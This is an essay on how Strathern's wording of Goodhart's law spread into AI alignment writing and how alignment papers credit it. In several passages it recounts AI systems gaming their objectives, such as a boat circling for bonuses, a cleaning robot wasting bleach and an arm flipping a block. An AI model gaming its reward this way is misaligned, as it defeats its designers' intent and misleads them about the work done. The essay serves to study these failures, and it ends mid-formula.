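# How Marilyn Strathern's phrasing of Goodhart's law became standard in AI alignment writing

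## Who wrote "when a measure becomes a target", and what did it mean?

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is the usual wording of Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, reworking a line that Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, had published the year before. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose own remark dates from 1975 and concerns the money supply.

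The sentence has since become a stock quotation in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Developers can rarely write down what they want, the true goal, in a form that a computer can optimise, so they train the system on a proxy that they can measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call these the "goal" and the "metric" and study the discrepancy between them. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated racing boat for which the true goal was finishing the race and the proxy was collecting bonuses. The boat learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

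### A remark about money

In July 1975 Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, spoke at a conference in Sydney. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists two papers by him in the conference volumes, which came out in revised form in 1976. In one of them, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", he jokingly named "Goodhart's law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (Young, 2025) describes the remark as an aside that began "Ignoring Goodhart's law", after which Goodhart got on with his subject.

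The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the amount of money in an economy to national income, and through income to inflation. Economists measure money with several totals, called monetary aggregates. A narrow aggregate counts cash and current accounts, and a broad one adds various savings deposits. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, but if an aggregate moves in step with total spending, it can target that aggregate instead. Goodhart had done such research himself. Goodhart and Crockett's *The importance of money*, a paper from the Bank's Economic Section, was largely his work.

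Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's own later account of what went wrong. Each country that adopted a monetary target tended to pick the aggregate whose relationship with incomes had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The years just before had brought an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates, so some weakening was to be expected. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen. Chance could explain some of that, because the aggregate with the best record when a target is chosen has probably benefited from some luck. But there is later evidence that targeting itself matters. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a 1985 study of several developed economies in which the targeted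 aggregate behaved differently from the untargeted ones in every country.

Goodhart counts the United Kingdom among the countries that adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s, but Hotson (2020), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, dates the first British targets to 1976, a year after the Sydney conference. The government had earlier set a limit on credit. In his April 1970 budget the Chancellor, Roy Jenkins, capped domestic credit expansion at £900 million for the coming year, and *The long road to 1981* stresses that this was not a target for the money supply. Goodhart therefore made his remark before Britain had the targets that people now associate with it, above all those of the Thatcher government.

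"Collapse" here means that a measure no longer predicts what it used to, even if it is still counted correctly. Suppose that money and incomes have both grown by 10% a year for a decade. The central bank now holds money growth to 5% and expects income growth to slow to the same rate. Banks and their customers shift business into arrangements that the official definition of money leaves out, and incomes keep growing by 10%. A University of Cambridge page on the law quotes a 1990–91 reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial asset.

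A question-and-answer piece from Lancaster University illustrates the point with an example from outside banking. A government that wants slower population growth might notice that wedding rings, marriages and births go together, and restrict the sale of rings. Couples would marry without rings, or have children without marrying. The link between rings and births depended on a custom, which people would stop following once rings were hard to buy, even if no one was trying to manipulate the statistics.

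Goodhart never claimed much for the remark. In the account that Central Bank Online reproduces, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation". He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart was not arguing against targets as such. Back of Mind's *Goodhart as epistemologist* points out that a man in his job could hardly have opposed them, and he had devised one of the Bank's own controls on bank lending, the "Corset", only the year before.

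### From the money supply to the 2.1

The law had begun to shift from being about relationships to being about measures well before Hoskin or Strathern took it up. In March 1986, The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* credited Goodhart with the lesson that a statistic that gives true readings when used for observation will give false ones as soon as somebody uses it for control. Its main example was sterling M3, a broad measure of money. The magazine added that the Chancellor had just given sterling M3 a target so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention to it, so by Goodhart's law the measure would doubtless become reliable.

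Hoskin's version, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", appeared in 1996 in a chapter titled "The 'awful idea of accountability'". Hoskin puts it directly after the words "Goodhart's Law", as the content of the law, without indicating that Goodhart had said something different. He calls it "one of the overriding laws of our times" and says it seems so hard to escape because it is "the inevitable corollary of that invention of modernity: accountability".

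The argument behind that phrase is historical. Strathern retells it, and Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reprints parts of her account. A 1792 proposal called for examiners to give every answer a numerical mark so that they could declare one candidate the best. Written examinations left a permanent record, and marks turned that record into a quantity. Once people could measure human performance, they could also set targets for it, and a description of how well students did became a statement of how well they ought to do. Hoskin thinks accountability grew out of this merging of "is" and "ought". On his view, measures keep turning into targets because holding people to account by numbers means using measures as targets. This claim is much broader than Goodhart's and has very little to do with monetary policy.

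Strathern is a British social anthropologist known for her studies of Melanesia. Her article *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examines what she and others called the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. British universities had come under national scrutiny for their teaching, research and administration. Strathern accepts that accountability matters, but argues that auditing takes on a momentum of its own and endangers the activity being inspected. She also argues that these practices partly began in universities, which is why the article goes back to the history of marking students.

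The famous sentence comes on page 308, in the middle of that history, and the next sentence applies it to degrees. British universities class degrees, from highest to lowest, as a first, an upper second ("2.1"), a lower second ("2.2") or a third. The more people expect a 2.1, Strathern writes, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". She adds that Hoskin describes this as Goodhart's law, after Goodhart's observation about monetary control. Her fifteen references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart. In *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska correctly present her sentence as a restatement of Goodhart that follows Hoskin.

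Her example requires no cheating. In a version with invented numbers, a department has 100 students whose degree classes follow their true order of merit. At first a 2.1 is a good result. Later everyone expects it, so students revise harder for it and tutors give more help to those just below the line.

| Degree class | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| 2.1 | 30 | 80 |
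| 2.2 | 45 | 8 |
| Third | 15 | 2 |

An employer wants to hire from the best 20 students in a class of 100 and interviews anyone with a 2.1 or better. Before the change, 40 students qualify, and half of them are among the best 20. Afterwards 90 qualify, and only about 22% of them are among the best 20, compared with 20% if the employer picked names from the class list at random. The certificate is now almost useless to the employer for finding the best 20, though every mark is honest and the 50 students who moved up may well have learned more than they otherwise would have. The employer could start asking for firsts, but then a first would become the expected result.

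Popular illustrations of the law usually involve people gaming the target. Hood and Piotrowska recall a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a nail factory that meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. They also note that Goodhart's original formulation did not include the word "gaming". Strathern's degree example does not depend on gaming either.

### How the claims differ

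Goodhart's original statement is about two quantities and an intervention. Money once predicted incomes, but the prediction failed when someone tried to control incomes through money. Strathern's sentence is about the usefulness of one measure, and usefulness depends on who is using the measure. In the invented department, a 2.1 still shows that a student reached a certain standard, and students with a 2.1 are still better than students with a 2.2. The regularity has held, but the measure no longer tells most of the students apart.

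The reverse can happen too, and the clearest case comes from a paper Goodhart co-wrote. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest past data and then applies it to new people who know the formula, as lenders do when they score credit applicants. Suppose each unit of some feature adds *b* points to the score, and exaggerating the feature by an amount *a* costs the applicant *ca*²/2. The applicant exaggerates until any more would cost as much as it gains, at *a* = *b*/*c*, and the score ends up too high by *b*²/*c*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, everyone exaggerates by half a unit and gains one point.

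The old relationship between score and outcome has broken, as Goodhart said it would. But everyone's score has risen by one point, so the score still ranks people correctly, and the statistician can correct for the change by subtracting one from every prediction. This works because the statistician knows how much effort exaggeration takes, and it takes everyone the same effort. If the effort depends on the size of the exaggeration relative to the applicant's true value, the statistician has to reduce the weight on the feature instead.

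The wording also differs in smaller ways. Goodhart wrote "tend to", while Hoskin wrote that "every" measure that becomes a target becomes bad. Strathern dropped "every" and said only that the measure stops being good, which is milder, but she did not restore "tend to". In these sentences, none of the three writers claims that optimising a proxy damages the true goal, which is a separate question.

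The American psychologist Donald Campbell did make a similar claim, known as Campbell's law. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, the more "corruption pressures" will act on it. From Lira's *Goodhart's Law* quotes the full wording, which adds that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has priority over Goodhart, since versions of his law go back to 1969. Rodamar has a good case on the dates. Campbell's subject, the use of indicators to judge social programmes and institutions, is also closer to Strathern's than monetary policy is. But Strathern does not cite Campbell either, and it was Goodhart's name that she got through Hoskin.

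Goodhart seems content with what became of his remark. In the account at Central Bank Online, he writes that Strathern "restated the same concept", without mentioning the differences above. He told an interviewer, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for a throwaway line in a speech than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. In Enria and Duarte Neves (2025), *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Charles Goodhart*, one of the interviewers states the law in Strathern's words, and he answers without correcting them. He also goes beyond her sentence by saying that both the people under a target and the authorities who set it change their behaviour, the authorities because they want to look successful and will adjust matters until they do.

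In their paper on machine learning, Hennessy and Goodhart quote Goodhart's 1975 statement rather than Strathern's sentence. In that paper, human applicants facing an algorithm distort the numbers, whereas alignment researchers mostly worry about the AI system's own optimisation. In the 2025 conversation, AI comes up only as a tool for supervising banks. No later comment by Strathern on the sentence, or by either Strathern or Goodhart on its use in AI alignment, has been found.

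## How did the sentence reach alignment writing?

By about 2000 Strathern's sentence was on the web under Goodhart's name. Michael McIntyre, of Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, kept two pages about the law on the department's website. On one of them, a short reference page, McIntyre (2000) points to Goodhart's own statement on page 96 of Goodhart's *Monetary Theory and Practice*, then writes that Strathern, following Hoskin, "re-stated Goodhart's Law more succinctly and more generally".

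Strathern's sentence was more succinct, with thirteen words to Goodhart's seventeen, but "more generally" is less accurate, because she had also changed what the law was about. Still, McIntyre gave full references for her article and for Hoskin's chapter, so from 2001 at the latest anyone who found the page could credit the sentence correctly.

McIntyre moves further from Goodhart's meaning by comparing the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. But Goodhart's remark was about using the money supply to guide policy, and economists had long measured the money supply without harm.

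The second page, *Audit, Education, and Goodhart's Law*, is a polemic against auditing. In it, McIntyre complains that patent examiners judge their own performance by the number of patents they approve, whether or not the patents make sense. The shortest statement of the law he had come across was "What's counted counts", from a BBC radio programme of November 1999. He ranks Strathern's sentence second and quotes it word for word without attributing it to her, though he thanks her near the end for her "socioanthropological perspectives". McIntyre was therefore already presenting the sentence in two ways, as Strathern's restatement of Goodhart's law and as the law itself.

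### A different definition on LessWrong

There is no evidence that anyone working on AI read McIntyre's pages. Writers on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, took the law from Wikipedia, in different wording from Strathern's. *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, a post online by 18 March 2010, uses Wikipedia's definition, which is that once policymakers turn a social or economic measure into a target, it will "lose any information content" that had qualified it for that role. The old LessWrong wiki had a nearly identical definition and referred readers to Wikipedia for more.

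Wikipedia's article now opens with Strathern's sentence and cites her for it. The 2010 post suggests that the article opened differently then, although the sentence may have appeared further down. It has not been established when the opening changed, or whether Wikipedia helped pass the sentence to AI researchers.

The older definition applies only to social and economic policy, so it is narrower than Strathern's sentence, but its claim is stronger. A measure that has lost all its information content is worthless, whereas the 2.1 in Strathern's example has only become less useful.

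The 2010 post also contains most of the ideas that alignment writers would later draw from the law. Superiors want a goal, G, that they cannot define, so they set a simpler target, G\*, that has usually correlated with G in the past. Subordinates look for every possible way to raise G\*, and those who pursue only G\* outcompete those who also pursue G, until G and G\* no longer correlate.

Of the remedies, the author favours coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The author reasons that if someone could define G completely, nobody would need a G\*. One commenter objected that the proposal is a black box for this purpose, because it offers no way to measure what people want. Another disputed the starting point, writing that superiors usually do know what they want but may find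 it hard to put into words, hard to commit to in a way that subordinates will believe, or expensive to measure.

More than fifty later posts and comments link to this post, including the introduction to a 2021 series on "reducing Goodhart". These links are a record of people passing the idea on, which we don't have for McIntyre's pages. They passed on the law and an application to AI, but not Strathern's wording.

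### Two altered versions in 2016

In June 2016, two texts stated the law in close variants of Strathern's wording. The first was David Manheim's Ribbonfarm essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*. Manheim, who later co-wrote the best-known taxonomy of Goodhart effects, traces the law to a 1975 paper on economic regulation and reports that people typically paraphrase it as "When a measure becomes a metric, it ceases to be a good measure." He doesn't attribute the paraphrase to anyone.

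"Metric" fits Manheim's usage, though it looks like a slip for "target". For him, a measure only describes something, and it becomes a metric when somebody uses it to make decisions. Test scores reflect learning and become metrics when schools use them to decide who graduates, just as bond ratings reflect the risk of default and become metrics when regulators use them to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

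His main example is a pair of consecutive university statistics courses. Grades in the first course help to predict grades in the second, and someone who only wants a prediction can ignore why, but someone who wants to improve results in the second course can't. More learning in the first course would help, while more generous marking would raise grades there without preparing students any better. The essay is mostly about schools, economics and management, but it also covers algorithms, with the example of Facebook selecting for sensational posts because it optimises for user engagement.

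The second text was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper was meant to turn worries about AI accidents into problems that researchers could start experimenting on. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. The paper lists Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking.

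"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the law with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer notices that, under ordinary circumstances, the robot's success at cleaning is proportional to the rate at which it uses supplies such as bleach. Because bleach use is easier to measure than cleanliness, the designer rewards the robot for using bleach. If the robot normally uses a litre for every ten rooms, it can now pour ten litres down the drain and earn the same reward as for cleaning a hundred rooms.

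Amodei and colleagues then give the law as a quotation, writing that "when a metric is used as a target", it stops being a good metric. This is Strathern's wording, with "metric" in place of "measure" and "is used as" in place of "becomes". They cite the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's Sydney paper, a chapter of *Monetary Theory and Practice*, the book McIntyre had pointed to. That chapter contains Goodhart's remark about statistical regularities but not the words in quotation marks.

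"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains its bleach example in terms closer to Goodhart's own than the sentence it quotes. It describes a correlation that holds under normal conditions but breaks down when something optimises hard for one of the correlated quantities. This is nearly Goodhart's 1975 point, applied to a robot instead of a central bank. The paper also treats another source of reward hacking as a special case of the law. Its example is an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still, so that clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful.

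The machine learning paper responded to the view that a bad objective is just one designer's mistake, to be fixed case by case. It treated wrong objectives as the result of general causes, which researchers could study and reduce. Goodhart's law, a proverb from economics, already named one such cause and could be quoted in one line.

The two 2016 versions put "metric" in different places, so neither looks like a copy of the other. Perhaps both came from memory. By 2016 the wording was familiar enough for writers to use it without looking it up, and none of these texts connects it with Strathern.

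### "A standard formulation"

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, quoted Strathern's sentence exactly in *Goodhart's Curse*, a page that LessWrong preserves. He calls it a "standard formulation" of Goodhart's law and names no author for it. The page is undated, but he wrote it for Arbital, an explanatory website of the mid-2010s, so it probably dates from roughly the same years as *Concrete Problems*.

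Yudkowsky follows the sentence immediately with what he calls Goodhart's original formulation, slightly misquoted ("when pressure is placed upon it" instead of "once pressure is placed upon it"). He presents the two as versions of a single law and does not discuss how they differ. One of his examples, bank regulation, is close to Goodhart's own field. If regulators require banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, under an exact definition, accountants will adjust the balance sheets to satisfy that definition, and the figure will become a worse guide to whether a bank is stable. His other example is IBM, which he says once paid programmers by the line of code.

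The rest of the page doesn't rely much on either wording. Yudkowsky's subject is Goodhart's curse, his term for the tendency of strong optimisation of a proxy to select cases where the proxy overstates the true goal. He derives it by combining Goodhart's law with a result from decision theory about choosing the option with the highest estimated value. The sentence introduces the law to readers who may not know it, which is its most common use in alignment writing.

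### The taxonomy that leaves it out

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is the text that alignment researchers most often associate with Goodhart's law. It sorts the ways optimising a proxy can fail into four types. In the February 2019 version, Manheim and Garrabrant quote Goodhart's original statement in a footnote, but they do not use Strathern's sentence or cite her. In the same footnote, they warn that people have stretched the law "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means".

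Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition also follows Goodhart. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and the proxy for it. "Collapse" and "statistical" are Goodhart's words, and the definition doesn't mention a measure ceasing to be good. This suits a paper meant to separate the ways a relationship can fail, since Strathern's sentence gives only the result and would fit all four types equally well. They admit that they depart from Goodhart in one respect. Because nobody had stated the law formally, their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

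The taxonomy grew out of a LessWrong post by Scott Garrabrant, dated 30 December 2017, which also starts from Goodhart's own statement. Garrabrant very likely knew Strathern's wording, since the Arbital copy of Yudkowsky's page credits him with one of its mathematical examples. Abram Demski and Garrabrant used the four variants in *Embedded Agency* (2019), their long essay on the problems of an AI system that is part of the world it reasons about.

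The taxonomy does not include Strathern's sentence, but the wording had become so expected that somebody added it to a copy on Fermat's Library, a website where people annotate papers. The annotator wrote in the margin that the law "is often stated as" Strathern's sentence.

Gordon Worley, writing on alignment in the same year, cited Strathern but changed her words, unlike Yudkowsky. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, quotes the sentence exactly and cites the 1997 article, but calls its author "Mary Strathern". He presents the sentence as her paraphrase of a problem that Campbell and Goodhart had each identified, Campbell apparently first, and does not mention Hoskin in this account.

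### A request for Hoskin's chapter

Strathern's article cites a chapter by Hoskin, but it was in an essay collection and hard to get online. Someone requested it on the *LessWrong help desk*, a thread where members find papers for one another. They were researching the history of Goodhart's law, particularly the version people quote, which was "seemingly" by Strathern. The request included her paragraph on the 2.1 and the full reference to Hoskin.

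The person was almost certainly Manheim. Someone using his username replied that he had "also just requested this" on Reddit. The exchange is undated, but Reddit numbers its posts in sequence, and the number of his post suggests he made the request around April 2021, after both of his papers on the law. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for tracking down obscure sources, offered to order a scan if the Reddit request failed, and then ordered one. A copy of the chapter is now on Gwern's website.

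Over about five years, Manheim had gone from an altered, anonymous paraphrase to Goodhart's own words, then to Strathern's, and finally to the source behind hers. The reference he needed had been on McIntyre's page since 2001. His search is the clearest evidence that the sentence's history was not common knowledge among the people who wrote most about the law. Since even a co-author of the standard taxonomy had to look for it, other alignment researchers could hardly have been expected to know it.

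### Lists of gamed objectives

Meanwhile, other researchers were collecting cases in which an AI system satisfied its stated objective without doing what the designer intended. They came to call this specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues had already mentioned one such case, in which experimenters used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to design a circuit that would keep time. The winning circuit was a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. It had no timekeeping of its own, so it would presumably have failed in another room.

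Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered many such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a researcher selected simulated creatures for speed over a short trial, hoping for walkers or crawlers. This proxy instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling from a height is fast. The paper names Goodhart's law and cites both Campbell and Goodhart, but does not use Strathern's sentence. Lehman quoted it in 2019, writing alone about the safety of the same methods.

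Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published her own list in April 2018 and invited readers to add to it. She and Ramana Kumar then explicitly linked such cases to the law in *Classifying Specification Problems as Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), which maps them onto the four types in the taxonomy.

In 2020 Krakovna and several colleagues described some of the cases in an article for DeepMind. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. A stacked block sits higher than a block on the table, so the designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block upside down on the table instead of stacking it.

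## Whom do alignment papers credit for the sentence?

Since 2020, writers on AI have credited Strathern's sentence to Strathern, to Goodhart, or to Goodhart together with a management scholar, and some have used it without credit. One well-known paper quotes her words and credits Hoskin. The twelve texts compared below were chosen to cover the different kinds of credit, so they can't show how common each kind is.

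### Strathern or Hoskin

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, are the most careful of the twelve. They attribute the sentence to "anthropologist Marilyn Strathern", cite her 1997 article, and call it probably the best-known rephrasing of Goodhart's law. They then quote Goodhart's original statement, citing his 1975 paper. Their history of the law also includes Lucas and Campbell but omits Hoskin, so a reader would think that Strathern reworked Goodhart directly.

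El-Mhamdi and Hoang had a practical reason to care about the wording, because they turn it into mathematics. Suppose someone keeps only the options that score highest on a measure. They ask whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among those options. If the correlation is zero or negative, they write, the measure "ceases to be a good measure". Unlike the banks in Goodhart's case, nobody in this model changes their behaviour because of the target.

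Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite both Strathern's article and an entry that Goodhart wrote in 2015 for *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking*. Both sources contain the sentence. Thomas and Uminsky report that Goodhart's entry gives it as the popular phrasing of his law, so citing him for it is correct.

Thomas and Uminsky also suggest why Strathern's wording appeals to people in machine learning. Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a cost function, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, so deep learning is by definition "a process in which a measure is the target". Goodhart's phrase about a statistical regularity is harder to apply to machine learning. In the same year Manheim also cited the right article, though under the name "Mary Strathern".

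*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the paper that credits Hoskin. It is about reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use them to train other models. The paper opens with Strathern's exact words, calls them "an adage", and cites nobody for them. Near the end, Gao and colleagues write that Hoskin first introduced the law "in its modern formulation", and that Campbell and Goodhart had introduced many of the key ideas earlier. Their reference list includes Hoskin's chapter, Campbell's 1969 article and Goodhart's 1975 paper, but nothing by Strathern.

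Crediting Hoskin with the formulation is fair, and more accurate than most papers' attributions, because he is the first person known to have put "measure" and "target" together in this way. But the wording on the paper's first page isn't his. A reader who follows the reference will find "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and may well conclude that Gao and colleagues misquoted it. They don't explain how they came across the chapter. Gwern had ordered a scan of it about a year earlier, which may have made it easier to find.

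### Goodhart, for words he did not write

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, open a section on Goodhart's law with the sentence and attribute it to "Charles Goodhart". The only work by Goodhart in their reference list is the 1984 reprint of his Sydney paper, published thirteen years before the sentence. The list includes nothing by Strathern or Hoskin. Amodei and colleagues had cited the same reprint in 2016 for their altered version of the sentence.

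The misattribution to Goodhart doesn't affect the argument of *Elephant in the Room*, which is that researchers reuse existing reward models without checking how well they match human preferences. Liu and colleagues tested several that earlier work had relied on and found that some did little better than chance. The quotation also seems to have been reused without being checked against Goodhart's chapter, which doesn't contain it.

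Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, is a milder case. Neth states Goodhart's law in Strathern's exact words but cites Goodhart's 1975 paper and an article from the same year by the management scholar Steven Kerr. Neth doesn't use quotation marks, so the paper isn't claiming that either of them wrote the sentence, and writers often cite a source for an idea they have put in their own words. But this wording is Strathern's, and she wrote it 22 years after both articles appeared.

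Kerr is a good source for the idea. The title of Kerr's article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", is closer to Neth's subject than a remark about the money supply is. Neth asks when maximising a simplified measure of value leads to bad outcomes, and uses a separate term for that, "proxy failure". Neth's reference list also includes the published version of Thomas and Uminsky's paper, whose 2020 version correctly credits Strathern with the sentence.

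### No author named

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how AI models exploit flaws in the rewards that developers train them on. They introduce the sentence with "This dynamic follows Goodhart's Law" and give it no quotation marks, author or citation. Later in the same paragraph, they cite two papers for a more technical point about how a proxy breaks down on outputs unlike those in its training data.

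There is a case for leaving out the credit. People don't cite a source for a proverb, and Gao and colleagues call the sentence an adage, as do El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Omitting the credit at least doesn't send readers to the wrong book. But newcomers use surveys to find out where ideas come from, and this survey cites well over a hundred other works.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, don't name an author for the sentence either, but they add that the principle first appeared in economics. That is true of Goodhart's remark, which was a joke about the money supply, but not of Strathern's wording. They also use Goodhart's name for a much bigger claim, the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which is the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

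In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quote Goodhart's original statement and correctly cite the 1984 reprint. They then give Strathern's sentence as a simpler version, with no source, so a reader would naturally take both quotations to be Goodhart's. They illustrate the law with a student who cheats in an exam and gets a better mark without understanding any more. Strathern also wrote about exams, but her example didn't depend on cheating.

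### The law without the sentence

Some papers avoid the problem by not using Strathern's sentence. Hennessy and Goodhart quote Goodhart's own statement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe the law in their own words. They write that people often use the name "Goodhart's Law" for the observation that optimising proxies tends to lead to "perverse instantiations", meaning results that satisfy the letter of a goal but not its intent, and that this observation "is attributed to Goodhart (1975)".

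That is correct as a report of how people use the name, and it contains no quotation that could be wrong. But Goodhart's own observation was slightly different, since he didn't say that the result would be perverse.

The most recent text in the sample, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026), cites Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy for the law and paraphrases the law as the idea that optimising against a metric makes the metric less effective. It treats overoptimization, in which a higher proxy score means a worse result on the true goal, as an "extreme form" of the law. This distinction is useful because Strathern's sentence covers only the milder effect. Liu and colleagues also cite the taxonomy for the law, in their introduction. The taxonomy is a reasonable source for a paraphrase, but not for Strathern's sentence, which it doesn't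 contain.

| Text | Year | Wording used | Source credited | Does that source contain the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Uminsky | 2020 | Strathern's sentence | Strathern 1997 and Goodhart 2015 | Yes, both do |
| Manheim | 2020 | Strathern's sentence | "Mary Strathern" 1997 | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Strathern's sentence | Hoskin 1996, for the "modern formulation" | No, but it has a close version |
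| Skalse and colleagues | 2022 | Their own words | Goodhart 1975 | Nothing quoted |
| Hennessy and Goodhart | 2023 | Goodhart's original statement | Goodhart | Yes |
| Karwowski and colleagues | 2023 | Goodhart's original statement, then Strathern's sentence | Goodhart 1984 for the statement, nobody for the sentence | Yes, for the statement |
| Liu and colleagues | 2024 | Strathern's sentence | Goodhart | No |
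| Kovarik and colleagues | 2024 | Strathern's sentence | No author named, only an origin in economics | No author to check |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | 2024 | Strathern's sentence, then Goodhart's original statement | Strathern 1997 and Goodhart 1975 | Yes, each for its own wording |
| Neth | 2026 | Strathern's sentence | Goodhart 1975 and Kerr 1975 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Strathern's sentence | Nobody | No author to check |
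| Aouad and colleagues | 2026 | Their own words | Manheim and Garrabrant 2018 | Nothing quoted |

### Who deserves the credit?

Goodhart has a good claim to the idea, and he named the law himself. Campbell had a similar idea earlier, but Hoskin and Strathern both took theirs from Goodhart. Goodhart's claim to the sentence is weak because he didn't write it and hasn't said that he did, though he has accepted it as a restatement of his law and quotes it in his encyclopedia entry.

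Hoskin deserves more credit than he usually gets. Strathern's sentence has the same structure and key words as his, close enough that a strict examiner would expect a citation, which she gave. Hoskin's idea wasn't entirely new, since The Spectator had made much the same point in 1986, but he supplied the wording and applied the law far beyond monetary policy.

Strathern wrote the words, so a paper that quotes them should cite her. It would be odd to credit her with the law itself, though, because she presented it as Hoskin's version of something Goodhart had noticed. She contributed a milder, more memorable wording and the example of the 2.1, which does not appear in Goodhart's chapter on monetary policy.

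A paper can credit all three people correctly in one sentence:

> Strathern (1997) wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", rewording Hoskin's (1996) version of Goodhart's (1975) law.

Few papers on reward models have room for even that much history, and a shorter credit will do if it fits the quotation or claim it accompanies. Strathern alone is enough for the quotation, while Goodhart is the right source for the claim that a statistical relationship breaks down when someone tries to use it for control.

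Several of these papers also make a stronger claim that needs a different source, because Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern didn't make it in the statements that people quote. Gao and colleagues go straight from the sentence to the claim that too much optimisation against a reward model eventually hinders the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues write that, according to Goodhart's law, optimising a proxy should at first improve performance on the true objective and later make it worse. Crediting this claim to an old law is more misleading than crediting the thirteen-word sentence to the wrong person, which does little harm. Readers may think that economists settled the matter in 1975, although AI researchers have had to test it for themselves.

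## Is the sentence true of AI systems?

People use Strathern's sentence to make three different claims about AI. The mildest is that optimising a proxy makes it overstate the true goal, so the best-scoring option is worse than its score suggests. A stronger claim is that the proxy stops tracking the true goal, so a higher score no longer means a better result. The strongest is that optimising the proxy makes results on the true goal worse. Strathern's remark about the 2.1 was the second kind of claim. Optimising an imperfect proxy almost always makes it overstate the goal, but whether the other two problems occur depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

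### Why the winner is overrated

Yudkowsky bases Goodhart's curse on a fact about auctions. If many bidders guess honestly at what an item is worth, the winner probably guessed too high. Similarly, an AI system that estimates the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action's value.

In his example there are ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a typical error of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a typical error of $100. No estimate is biased, since each is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12. But each bad action has a better than one-in-three chance of being estimated above that, so a bad action has the highest estimate of all ten about nine times in ten.

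On average, the chosen action loses about $17, while picking one of the ten at random would lose $5, so here the system would do better to ignore its estimates. Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow as AI becomes more capable, because a system that searches more options will find larger errors. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the system looks for high estimates and many of the highest are mistakes.

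The example depends on the bad actions having the large errors. Suppose instead that each option's score is its true value plus a random error, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of zero and the same variance. Then

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

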